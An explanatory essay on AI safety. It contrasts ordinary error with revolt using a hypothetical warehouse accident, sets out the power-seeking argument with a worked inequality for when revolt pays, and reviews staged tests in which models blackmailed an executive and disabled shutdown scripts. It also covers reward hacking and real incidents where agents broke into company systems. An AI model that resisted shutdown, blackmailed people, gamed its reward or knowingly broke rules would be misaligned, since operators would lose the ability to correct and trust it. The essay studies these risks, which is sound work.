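# Would a Highly Capable AI Rebel Against Its Operators, or Fail Through Ordinary Error?

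## Two kinds of failure and how to tell them apart

People who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how it would come to cause serious harm. Some expect a highly capable system to knowingly act against its operators, for instance by resisting shutdown or hiding what it is doing. Others expect it to make a serious mistake while doing its job, as a railway signaller or an autopilot can. The two failures call for different precautions, so a company that guards against the wrong one can spend heavily and still fail to prevent the harm.

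Either kind of failure can cause the same physical event. In a hypothetical warehouse, an AI system reads the cameras, badge readers and motors, and starts and stops the conveyors. A belt jams, the system halts it, and a technician climbs in to clear the jam. Eleven minutes later, the system restarts the belt with the technician still inside, injuring them. The injury and the logged command are the same in all five versions below.

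- (a) Dust covers a sensor, which misses the technician. Nothing else in the system's data shows that anyone is there.
- (b) The data do show it, because the technician's badge has entered the conveyor cage and has not left. But a camera picks up a gate swinging shut, and the system wrongly infers that the technician has gone.
- (c) The system detects a person on the belt. Its objective counts parcels per hour and omits people, so the detection has no bearing on what it does.
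- (d) The system detects the technician and has an instruction never to run a belt with a person on it. It restarts anyway, to meet its hourly target.
- (e) The operators will switch the system off if the belt stands idle for a quarter of an hour. The system detects the technician, and restarts the belt as part of a plan to stop them.

"Operators" here means the people or organisation that deploy an AI system, instruct it and may stop it. How they should respond to a failure depends on whether the system rebelled or made an ordinary error.

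### Four names for the five versions

The dusty sensor and the misread gate are both ordinary errors, meaning harm from a wrong perception, inference or action by a system that does not recognise the harm it is causing. They need different repairs. A second sensor of another type would have detected the technician behind the dust, but it would not have prevented the gate error, because the system already had the badge record and let a bad inference override it. Preventing that error requires a system that reasons better, or a rule that counts a person as present until the badge leaves the cage. Ordinary errors do not always come from one faulty part, since complex and tightly coupled systems also produce what the sociologist Charles Perrow called normal accidents.

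Version (c) is goal misspecification, meaning the objective leaves out or distorts something the operators care about. Better cameras would not help, and a more capable system might run the belt harder. Fixing it requires rewriting the objective, which takes more than adding a line about people, because the next omission may concern forklifts or fire doors.

A knowing violation occurs when an AI system does something it can tell is forbidden in order to finish a task or score well, without seeking control. In version (d), the instructions already include the rule about people, so repeating it is unlikely to help. The operators need to train the system to follow the rule even when that means handling fewer parcels, and to monitor it so that they catch a breach before the motor starts.

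Version (e) is a revolt, in which an AI system knowingly acts against its operators to escape, weaken or replace their control. The system treats the shutdown as an obstacle because staying switched on helps it achieve other goals. Researchers call this kind of goal instrumental. Operators facing a revolt cannot rely on the system's own reports or on any safeguard it can alter.

An interlock might have saved the technician in every case. It is a simple device, separate from the main controller, that blocks a dangerous action whatever command the controller sends. One example is a switch that cuts the motor's power while the cage is occupied. But unlike a fault caused by dust, a system that is pursuing a target or trying to avoid shutdown may find a way around the switch if it has the access.

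### Agents, training and misaligned goals

The warehouse system is an agent, an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools or machines rather than only answering questions. It checks the state of the building, acts, checks the result and acts again, usually without a person approving each step. Many current agents are built around a language model.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes how developers train such a model in two phases. In pre-training, the model receives the start of a passage and predicts the next word. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the correct word more probable. In fine-tuning, the model produces several answers to one prompt, people rate them, and further adjustments make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Developers can also train an agent on whole tasks, with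 a program or a person scoring each attempt. Because developers choose the examples and the scores rather than writing rules for the resulting behaviour, they have to test the system to find out what it has learned.

The warehouse system may instead be misaligned, meaning that its learned goals or tendencies differ from what its developers and operators intended. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a statement of Google DeepMind's safety strategy, traces misalignment to two sources. One is specification gaming, in which the reward or the training data give the system incentives that conflict with its designers' wishes. The other is goal misgeneralisation, in which the system learns an unintended goal that fits the training data but produces bad results in new situations. Suppose that every simulated injury in the warehouse system's training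 set off an alarm and lost it points. Avoiding injuries and avoiding alarms would then earn exactly the same score. In a real warehouse with a broken alarm, a system that had learned only to avoid alarms could injure someone and still meet its goal.

Reward hacking, the more familiar name for specification gaming in practice, means scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Shah and colleagues imagine a coding system that is rewarded for the number of its changes that go into use. It learns to get changes accepted rather than to write good code, so it writes mediocre tests that are easy to pass and takes shortcuts where human reviewers are unlikely to notice. Similarly, a warehouse agent rewarded for the number of parcels counted could send empty boxes past the counter.

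An agent can hack its reward with or without knowing that it is cheating. If nothing in its instructions or training marks sending the empty boxes as cheating, the fault lies in the objective. If it has a clear instruction not to send them and does so anyway, it knowingly violates that instruction. Neither case is a revolt, because the agent is pursuing a score, not trying to weaken anyone's control over it.

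### Misalignment and mistakes

Shah and colleagues divide the risks from AI into four areas. In misuse, a user instructs the system to cause harm. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. In a mistake, the system produces a harmful output without knowing that it would lead to consequences the developer did not intend. In their example, an agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line and burns it out because it does not know the line needs maintenance. Structural risks come from many people, organisations and AI systems interacting, with no single one at fault. The areas overlap, and Shah and colleagues expect many real cases to involve more than one.

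They defined the categories according to which remedies apply. Mistakes come from a lack of capability or information, so a more capable system is a large part of the remedy. They also suggest keeping AI out of settings with extreme stakes, passing its actions through a "shield" that checks them before they take effect, and deploying in stages. For misalignment, they propose better oversight during training and, in case the training fails, security measures that treat the AI as an untrusted insider. The choice of remedy therefore depends on whether the system acted "knowingly". Greater capability should help a system that misread the gate, but there is no similar reason to expect it to help with one that read the gate correctly and restarted the belt to prevent a shutdown.

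On this scheme the dusty sensor is plainly a mistake, and the last two versions are plainly misalignment. The throughput objective is less obvious, because most people would say that a system with no term for human safety did not *know* it was doing wrong. Shah and colleagues use "know" in a "very expansive" sense that covers the training process as well as the system. They count behaviour as misaligned when the harm comes from an "intrinsic reason", a factor that the system could in principle predict and that must therefore be present in the system or its training. A reward function that leaves people out is such a factor, so the throughput case counts as misalignment. An "extrinsic reason" lies in surroundings that the system had no information about, as when it jokes about death to a user who happens to be at a funeral. By the same test, a model that marks down loan applicants from minority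 groups is misaligned, even if nothing in it resembles a decision to discriminate.

That breadth suits a developer, who has to correct a bad reward function and a deceptive model in the same training process. It is much less useful for deciding whether a system has rebelled, because it puts a line someone forgot to include in an objective in the same category as a plan to defeat the off switch. Goal misspecification therefore needs its own name, even though it can produce misalignment.

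In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) instead classify risks by who or what bears the main responsibility. Their categories are misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, and they treat accidents as an amplifier that makes all three more likely and more severe. The dusty sensor therefore has no category of its own in their scheme. Anyone comparing two estimates of "misalignment risk" should check which classification each author had in mind.

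### What it can mean for a machine to know

These distinctions don't require a view on whether machines are conscious. The most minimal definition of machine belief concerns only behaviour. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses a test similar to one proposed by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, under which a model believes something if it consistently says so, or says things consistent with it, when asked directly. An investigator could ask the warehouse system in twenty different ways whether anyone is in the cage, but the system's answers may not match whatever controlled the motor.

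A stricter approach examines what happens inside the model. *Are language models rational?* (2024) distinguishes a model whose internal states represent the world from one that merely predicts text reliably. On Herrmann and Levinstein's account, a model of the first kind would mark claims internally as true or false. They give four criteria for these marks, each a matter of degree: the marks should be accurate, cohere logically, work the same way across subjects, and be used by the model in producing its output. Researchers look for such marks with probes, which are small separate models used to infer the larger model's beliefs from its internal activity alone. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to inferring from a brain scan whether a person thinks a sentence is true. They leave open the possibility that language models contain nothing that meets the criteria.

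The criterion of use matters most after an accident. A camera module might detect a person without that information ever reaching the part of the system that issues the restart. It would be odd to say that the system acted knowing the person was there. Under the looser definition in Shah and colleagues, the reason would count as intrinsic if a probe could recover the fact from the system's internal activity. Version (b) is therefore a less certain case of honest error than it looks. If a probe showed that the system still registered somebody in the cage when it wrote in its reasoning that the cage was empty, the accident would start to look like version (d).

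A knowing violation requires the system both to register that a person is inside and to be able to tell that its operators forbid the restart. In the throughput version, it registers the person but can't tell that its operators forbid it to restart.

Herrmann and Levinstein thought in 2024 that behaviour would reveal little about a model's beliefs, because models only produced text and did no long-term planning. Behaviour is more informative now that agents can work for many hours and leave a long record of what they did and the information they had at the time. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had to work from such records in 2026, after Claude agents broke into real companies' systems during security exercises. It first reported that Claude had apparently mistaken the targets for part of a simulation, because Claude repeatedly called them that in its written reasoning. Anthropic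 later withdrew this account and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude said it believed.

Its second investigation used four kinds of evidence. Investigators read the model's reasoning, which can omit things that affect the outcome. They asked the model follow-up questions, but the answers were unstable. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the worst case, admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see the reply. They examined the model's internal activity, which weakly suggested that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state. They also edited the evidence shown to the model and re-ran it from chosen points in the record. Stronger signs that the target was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention real-world harm but did not meaningfully change what it did, and it stopped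 only when the proof was unambiguous.

The re-runs are the most persuasive of the four because they test what the action depended on without relying on the system's own account. In the warehouse case, investigators could replay the eleventh minute with the badge record made impossible to overlook. If the system now waits, the bad inference explains the accident. If it still restarts, the belief that the cage was empty did not cause the restart. Investigators could then lower the hourly target to see whether the restart disappears, and afterward restore the target and cancel the planned shutdown. If the restart disappears only when the shutdown is cancelled, that is fair evidence of version (e). However, a capable system may detect the test and behave differently in it.

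Wider research gives some support for trusting what a model does over what it says about itself. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies of models from before mid-2025 and advised regulators to prioritise behavioural tests of deception over self-report. It also found that self-knowledge is hard to distinguish from memorised text in tests of what a model knows about itself.

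Even good evidence may not place a case clearly in either category. Anthropic concluded that its models had shown "biased reasoning", meaning that they read the evidence selectively in ways that justified carrying on. That lies somewhere between the misread gate and the knowing restart, and people recognise the same habit in each other. In a technical paper on a separate incident in July 2026, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the UK's AI Security Institute said it was uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

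### Why "loss of control" is wider than revolt

Laws and company policies mostly use the term "loss of control" rather than "revolt" or "error", and the term as defined covers more than rebellion. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The Code lists deception and power-seeking among the possible origins, but the definition applies whenever humans lose that ability, whatever the cause.

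*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, looked for an agreed definition of "loss of control" and found none. Some definitions require that there be no clear path to regaining control, while the European one allows for recovery. Older industries use the phrase without implying that the machine has a motive. In aviation it can mean that an aircraft has left its intended flightpath, and in road safety that a car has yawed off the driver's line.

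The paper proposes three degrees of loss of control, based on how severe an event is and how hard it is to stop. A "deviation" does some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction. The scale doesn't take motive into account, so the warehouse accident would be a deviation in all five versions, including the one in which the system was resisting its own shutdown.

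Stix and colleagues also name two triggers, misalignment and "pure malfunction". In a pure malfunction, a system stops working as intended although nothing is wrong with its goals. They cite the early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, which had a string in their vocabulary so rare that a question about its meaning produced an explanation of the word "distribute". They argue that such faults would remain even if somebody solved misalignment entirely. Uuk and colleagues, however, write that a perfectly aligned system will remain controllable. That is hard to reconcile with the dusty sensor, unless "controllable" means only that the operators can still stop the belt once they hear the shout. The two reports agree that a misaligned system can stay under control if the safeguards around it are good enough.

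People can also give control away. Uuk and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems circumvent or oppose oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people hand over decisions, out of trust or under competitive pressure, until the decisions are too complex or opaque for anyone to check. Only some active loss of control is revolt, because an unpredictable system can escape its developers' control without seeking power. Uuk and colleagues accept that this case fits their definition but leave it out of their review.

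*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in separating the two ideas. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which requires, among other things, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Any of these steps can fail. The dusty sensor is a failure of sensing and the misread gate is a failure of decision. In both cases the warehouse company loses control of something it cares about, but no machine gains control of anything. The paper adds that control always belongs to a particular person or organisation, at a particular level. The technician has lost much more than the company, which lost control of one conveyor for about a minute and still runs the business.

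## The argument that a capable AI would turn on its operators

In version (e) of the warehouse accident, the system restarts the belt so that its operators will not switch it off, although nobody programmed it to care about staying on. The argument for expecting such behaviour from capable AI doesn't rely on malice or a survival instinct. A system that is good at planning will recognise that it can't finish its work after a shutdown, and some systems, the argument runs, will act on that. It has five premises:

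1. Developers will build capable systems as agents that plan.
2. Some of these agents will have goals that their operators did not intend.
3. For many goals, resources and staying switched on are useful.
4. Some agents will judge that acting against their operators pays.
5. Their operators will not stop them in time.

The oldest premise is that an AI would seek resources and try to avoid being shut down. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro described self-protection as a "drive" that goal-directed systems would have, and in 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual form. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith then built a complete argument around it in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which uses six premises, ending with the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Carlsmith put the chance of that outcome by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later at more than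 10%. Carlsmith's 2025 book chapter, *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, is a shorter version of the argument. A revolt against one company would need much less to go wrong, so someone can doubt Carlsmith's catastrophe and still take the five premises seriously.

### Developers will build agents that plan

The systems that worry Carlsmith have three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking, engineering or military strategy. They make and carry out plans using a model of the world. And that model is broad enough to predict, for example, what would happen if the system tried to stop people from turning it off. A program that plays Go makes plans, but it lacks the third property because its model covers only the board.

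Carlsmith expects developers to build such systems mainly because they would be useful. Running a company or a scientific experiment means choosing actions for their results, often in situations where trial and error is impractical. Planning might also be the easiest ability to train, or it might emerge in a system that developers trained for something else.

Narrow tools could perhaps do the same work. Carlsmith concedes that people have a poor record of predicting which human abilities a machine will need for a task. Self-driving cars, for example, manage with little understanding of the world beyond the road. But narrow tools can add up to an agent. A system that automates a chief executive's job might use one program to propose plans, another to forecast their earnings, another to predict whether a panel of judges would find them legal and ethical, and another to break them into tasks.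 The combined system pursues the company's earnings even though no single program does. People could check each step, but that would slow the system down and give competitors a reason to do without human checks.

This premise is easier to defend now than it was in 2021, when Carlsmith could still treat it as unclear whether the language model GPT-3 planned anything. Agents built on language models now work for hours with little supervision. The premise is still weaker for industrial controllers. A warehouse system that models only conveyor belts and badges can't work out how to prevent its own shutdown, but one built on a general-purpose language model might, because it was trained on a great deal of text about computers, companies and people.

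### Some agents will have goals nobody intended

Carlsmith considers goal misgeneralisation harder to rule out than a badly written objective, because training selects systems that score well without determining why they do. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans use birth control. In a simulation by Ackley and Littman, creatures could hide from predators among trees. They evolved such a strong attraction to trees that, once past breeding age, they starved rather than leave them.

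The philosopher David Thorstad finds such examples unconvincing because most of them involve very simple systems. One simple game-playing agent learned to hoard keys and ignore the chests they opened, but any current language model can explain why that would be a mistake. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) points out that language models understand what people mean. Thorstad tested this on a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours to speed up the trials. Asked to imagine itself in that position, GPT-4o refused to induce the tumours and explained that the point was to save lives.

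Carlsmith had already argued, however, that understanding an instruction is different from being motivated by it. Suppose developers train a sophisticated agent to obtain bananas in a world full of people. It may learn exactly what people mean by good behaviour, and behave well for as long as that brings it bananas. Thorstad's exchange with GPT-4o shows understanding, but it is weaker evidence of what a model would do with real tools and a target to meet. Experiments in which models blackmailed people or resisted shutdown test that more directly. Still, the training that taught a model to give the right answer may well have influenced its conduct too.

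The strength of this argument depends heavily on how the AI is trained. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, the researcher Alexander Turner says it is implausible that enlarging language models and adding light training on human feedback would produce a system that schemes against its developers. One reader replied with a different scenario, in which developers train a powerful reasoning system for an extremely long time on the results it achieves, until it pursues outcomes in all sorts of circumstances. This is closer to how developers now train agents on whole tasks. In *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expects training on long tasks of this kind to supply more of the capability in future models and to make serious misalignment more likely.

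Almost everyone can accept that some agents will have unintended goals, because the claim includes even small departures from the intended ones. As Thorstad notes, a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. A revolt requires a bigger mismatch, and how much bigger depends on what the system could gain by revolting.

### Many goals call for resources and staying switched on

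Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals would find the same intermediate goals useful. Bostrom's list, as Carlsmith gives it, includes staying in existence, acquiring resources, improving one's intelligence, developing technology, and keeping one's present goals. An agent that aims to sort parcels, for example, has a reason to keep that goal and resist retraining, because it will sort fewer parcels if its operators retrain it to pursue something else.

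A simple version of this has already appeared in a game. OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with blocks and ramps. The hiders earned points only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, so neither team was rewarded for touching the objects. The hiders still learned to wall themselves in with the blocks, the seekers learned to climb over with a ramp, and the hiders then learned to take the ramp and lock it away before the seekers could reach it. Carlsmith cautions that the setting was very simple and the experimenters seem to have designed it to see whether tool use would emerge.

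*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a general result about staying switched on. A small example shows the reasoning. Suppose switching the warehouse system off leads to one outcome, while leaving it on lets it choose among three: sorting parcels, counting stock or testing the belts. If the values of the four outcomes are drawn independently at random from the same distribution, with no ties, each outcome is equally likely to be the best. Being off is therefore best 25% of the time, and in the other 75% of cases the system has to stay on to reach its best outcome.

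This result does not depend on the distribution. Any four different values can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, of which six give the highest value to being off and 18 give it to something the system can do only while running. Turner and colleagues use a count of this kind to define what "most" goals favour. They keep the values fixed, shuffle them among the outcomes, and see which action is best in more of the arrangements. The tendency grows with the number of choices. If staying on offered 99 outcomes instead of three, it would be necessary for reaching the best outcome 99% of the time.

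"Power" in their paper means the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it by averaging how well an agent could do from a given position across many possible goals. If the values in the example are spread evenly between 0 and 1, being off is worth 0.5 on average, and the best of the three other outcomes is worth 0.75 on average. Staying on therefore gives the system more power in this sense, which does not require dominating anyone. By the same measure, a person has more power with money and less when physically restrained.

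The result about shutdown also assumes a patient agent that maximises its average reward over the long run. An agent that cared only about the next moment would compare being off with whatever single state came next, and would prefer each half the time. This suggests giving agents short-term goals, which Carlsmith thinks might well help. But companies have long-term aims, and will want agents that can run a factory or a research programme for years.

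### Why trained goals are not random draws

The 75% figure describes goals picked blindly, but developers choose what to reward, test the results and try to correct systems that misbehave. Suppose that, in 95% of the systems they train, being off has the highest value whenever the operators ask for a shutdown. Then only 5% need to stay on to get their best outcome, and if the training holds up, adding a thousand more things a running system could do won't change that. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, and that the theorems cover agents that act optimally, which trained systems in complicated settings rarely do. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and Tadepalli, extends the analysis to agents that need not be optimal, but it doesn't establish which goals training will produce.

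Counting possibilities is a poor guide to machine learning more generally. Of all the functions that fit a network's training examples, the vast majority give wrong answers on new ones. Trained networks often do well on new examples anyway, because training is more likely to produce some of those functions than others.

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), a working paper by Thorstad, raised five objections to such theorems, and Thorstad's later paper develops three against Turner and colleagues. One objection considers a person who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If that person's values were shuffled at random, robbery might rank highest. If blackmail and murder were added to the options, most shuffles would favour a crime. This doesn't make the person likely to commit a crime, or lucky to have turned out decent, because upbringing and moral learning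 don't shuffle values at random.

Another objection uses the same counting to reach the opposite conclusion. Thorstad imagines replacing the single off state with a large network of harmless states, called Dreamland, which an agent can enter but never leave. In the warehouse example, suppose that nine idle states, each a slightly different way of counting sheep, replace the off outcome. An idle state is then the best of the twelve outcomes 75% of the time. If the counting argument works, operators have an easy remedy, because adding idle states would lead most agents to choose to go idle. It is more natural to respond that a sophisticated agent would see the nine states as much the same and value them alike. But in that case, the number of outcomes is not a good guide to what the agent would do.

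Thorstad also distinguishes avoiding shutdown from taking over. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who also finds that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open. But Gallow argues that disempowering humans could close options off, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

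These objections narrow what the theorem shows. It still shows that a machine could resist shutdown without being given a humanlike instinct to survive, but it can't be used to estimate how often real systems will resist. The original informal argument is more useful for that. It holds that if a system has a goal that being off would frustrate, and understands this, it has a reason to stay on. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, traces that reason to the task people have set. Once they give a system a goal to pursue over a long period, it needs things like power and equipment to reach it. Fourie concludes that people should manage instrumental goals as a normal feature of advanced AI and not expect to engineer them away. An operator who takes that advice might start by giving the system shorter tasks.

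### Some agents will judge that revolt pays

An agent may decide not to pursue something useful because it values other things more. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if escape were guaranteed, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. Showing that power would help with most goals therefore doesn't show that agents will pursue it. To conclude that AI would disempower humanity, the argument must also show that agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. Thorstad thinks writers on the subject often establish that power is useful and assume the rest follows.

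An inequality makes the gap easier to see. Let C be the value of complying with the operators, measured by the system's own goals. Let W be the value if a revolt succeeds, L the value if it fails, and p the chance of success. Revolt pays when

p × W + (1 − p) × L > C

which, as long as winning is worth more than losing, is the same as p > (C − L) / (W − L).

Suppose the warehouse system has sorted 950 of the day's 1,000 parcels when the operators decide to switch it off for good. If it complies, its total stays at 950. If it revolts and fails, the operators no longer trust its work and undo all of it, so its total falls to zero. If it revolts and succeeds, its gain depends on its goal.

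| Goal | Comply (C) | Revolt succeeds (W) | Revolt fails (L) | Revolt pays if the chance of success exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort today's 1,000 parcels | 950 | 1,000 | 0 | 95% |
| Sort as many parcels as possible, with no end date | 950 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.095% |

With a 1% chance of success, revolt is worth 10 parcels to the system with the bounded goal and 10,000 to the one with the open-ended goal. Each would get 950 by complying. The two systems could be equally intelligent and have the same access to the off switch.

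Operators can change these numbers. If they will restart the system in the morning and keep it long enough to sort 400,000 parcels in all, then even with the open-ended goal, revolt is the better choice only if its chance of success exceeds 40%. Carlsmith observes that weak systems have a particularly good reason to cooperate, because they would struggle to take or keep power.

Carlsmith argues that most people never try to start a billion-dollar company because the effort is large and the odds are bad, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. On this view, people's lack of ambition partly reflects their circumstances, and a more capable AI would be in different ones. Thorstad thinks circumstances explain less than this, because most people wouldn't want to rule the world even if they expected to succeed.

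That suggests subtracting another term, H, from the left-hand side of the inequality. H is the value, in parcels, that the system itself places on not acting against people, whether or not the revolt succeeds. If H is 20,000 parcels, the system with the open-ended goal needs about a 2.1% chance of success for revolt to be worthwhile. If H is a million parcels or more, revolt is never worthwhile.

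Thorstad names two kinds of misalignment strong enough to support the argument. In "catastrophic underweighting", the system gives far too little weight to human disempowerment, so H is much too small. In "rapid swamping", H may be substantial, but the system values some achievable goal so highly that W outweighs it. An open-ended goal is especially prone to swamping, unless it includes a limit or a rule that no number of parcels can override. Thorstad sees no existing case of misgeneralisation that comes close to either, and argues that people who predict catastrophe still need to give a reason to expect one.

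This objection is strong against the claim that AI will disempower humanity, but weaker against the claim that it will revolt on a smaller scale. Deceiving one supervisor or copying a file to another server does far less harm than taking over the world, so a system with mostly decent values could still find that the inequality favours doing it. The premise also requires only some agents to reach that conclusion, so a company running 10,000 of them needs every one to reach the opposite conclusion every time.

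A system might also never consider revolt. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, sends electricity to one town but not another. It is misaligned and may do serious harm, but it isn't seeking power. It would be if it hacked into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted engineers who tried to remove it. Since training penalises any power-seeking that people can see, it might leave a system with a habit of not looking for ways to gain power, much as most people are in the habit of not considering murder. Carlsmith doubts that the habit would last in a system that had a bad goal and knew enough to see that seizing power would serve that goal. Murder rarely serves people's goals, and Carlsmith expects people to consider it more often in violent and lawless places, where it sometimes does.

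### Operators will not stop them in time

Operators have considerable advantages. They own the buildings and the power supply, and they can inspect a system before giving it access to anything important. An AI system that escaped would still be a long way from taking over. Redwood Research points out that it would have to outcompete humanity, no matter how reckless the company or how easy the escape.

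The operators' chance of stopping a revolt also affects whether one begins, because p in the inequality is the chance that they fail to stop it. Good monitoring lowers p, so fewer systems will judge a revolt worthwhile. But a system that estimates p accurately will wait until the odds improve, so the attempts that operators see are likely to come from systems that overrate their chances. The absence of attempts by a very capable system is harder to interpret, because the system may have no inclination to revolt or may expect to lose.

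Carlsmith's main reason for doubting that operators will cope is that a system seeking power would resist their attempts to stop it. Contamination from a nuclear accident is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. A power-seeking system might copy itself, mislead people about its goals, interfere with monitoring or make people more dependent on it. If a system caused harm without seeking power, Carlsmith thinks people would probably notice and contain the harm before it threatened humanity as a whole.

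Redwood Research gives three reasons to expect the danger of a revolt to grow with capability. More capable systems are likely to do more of their reasoning in forms that people can't read, which makes it easier for serious misalignment to develop undetected. Companies will also give these systems more work, more access and less supervision because doing so is productive, and this will make a revolt more likely to succeed. Finally, the systems will be better at carrying out a revolt, including sabotaging security, escaping control and competing with people afterwards.

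The analysis roughly estimates this risk for a company that takes no special precautions against hidden misalignment. For AI systems that make AI research three times faster, the estimated risk is roughly equivalent to a 0.25% chance of AI takeover. It rises to about 5% for systems that make research ten times faster, and to 25% for systems just able to automate it completely. These are one analyst's guesses, described as very uncertain. The steep rise is more informative than any single figure because it implies that a safe record with one generation of systems is weak evidence that the next will be safe.

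Thorstad and Redwood Research make nearly opposite predictions about goals. Thorstad expects more capable systems, trained in a wider range of situations, to misunderstand their purpose less often and less severely. Redwood Research expects them to become more likely to deliberately deceive their developers. Both could be partly right, since a system might understand its instructions better and also be better at hiding that it isn't following them. If Thorstad is right, far fewer systems would have a motive to revolt, but those that did would still be more capable of it. A successful revolt would also require a system to pursue the same wrong goal over many steps, which would be difficult if capable models' errors turn out to vary from one attempt to the next.

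Operators may get some warning. Redwood Research expects serious misalignment to become plausible well before AI systems have enough ability and access to make the overall risk large. It is less sure of this if models continue to reason in text that people can read. Misalignment might then become plausible only once systems were already very capable and widely used, although the total risk would be lower. Redwood also expects AI systems to be obviously powerful before the risk becomes very large, which will make burdensome precautions easier to justify. But by then the same systems will be doing a large share of their operators' work, so restricting them will also disrupt more of that work.

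## Evidence that AI systems knowingly act against their operators

Evidence about whether AI systems rebel comes from staged tests and from incidents on real networks. In a staged test, researchers give a system a reason to act against its operators and record what it does. They can change one detail at a time, but the company and its staff are invented, and the system may realise this. Real incidents have real victims, but investigators have to work out afterwards what the system was trying to do. By late 2026 there was a good deal of both kinds of evidence. It shows AI systems knowingly breaking rules to finish a task, sometimes on a surprisingly large scale. There is much less evidence that any of them has tried to get free of its operators.

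### Blackmail and sabotage in the tests of 2025

In the best-known staged test, *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers control of an email account at an invented company. In the main scenario, the model has a harmless business goal, such as promoting American industry. The emails reveal that an executive is having an affair and will replace the model that afternoon with one that has different goals. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

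Lynch and colleagues then varied the pressure on the models. A conflict between the model's goal and the company's plans was enough to make some models leak confidential documents, even when nobody was threatening to replace them. The threat of replacement could also lead to blackmail without any conflict over goals. With neither pressure, blackmail almost never occurred. Telling the models not to use personal information as leverage reduced blackmail but didn't stop it. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then did it anyway, so it is hard to call this an ordinary error. Within its fictional setting, it is the same kind of revolt as version (e) of the warehouse accident, because the model knowingly harms somebody to avoid being replaced.

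Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, tested resistance to shutdown more directly in 2025. It gave models a series of simple maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next problem. The model could disable the shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 did so in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the instructions also asked it to allow the shutdown. A fuller study, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025), found sabotage by several other models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5. The highest rate, under one version of the instructions, was 97%.

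*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), by Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind, offers a more mundane explanation. The model had been told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which instruction took priority. When they added that the shutdown took priority, o3 stopped resisting. On this reading, much of the sabotage was a wrong guess about what the operators wanted. Palisade's fuller study also found that the wording matters a great deal, but one of its results fits this explanation badly. Models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it appeared in the system prompt, where developers put the standing instructions that normally outrank a user's.

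The blackmail test is therefore better evidence of a willingness to rebel than the other experiment, but its weakness is that the scenario was fictional.

### How training changes the results

The models in those tests are now several generations old, and developers have had time to train their successors differently. *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, examined what kind of training reduces such misbehaviour. Working with older Claude models, they trained one to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. Its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though giving advice differs from acting as an agent. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems behaving well.

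Training directly on cases like those in the test was less useful, because it improved the model's score on that test but not its results in separate audits. A low rate on a famous scenario is therefore weak evidence of good behavior elsewhere, since a model trained on blackmail stories will probably behave well in blackmail stories. But the success of the advice training also means that the 96% blackmail rate reflected how one generation of models had been trained rather than a fixed property of capable AI.

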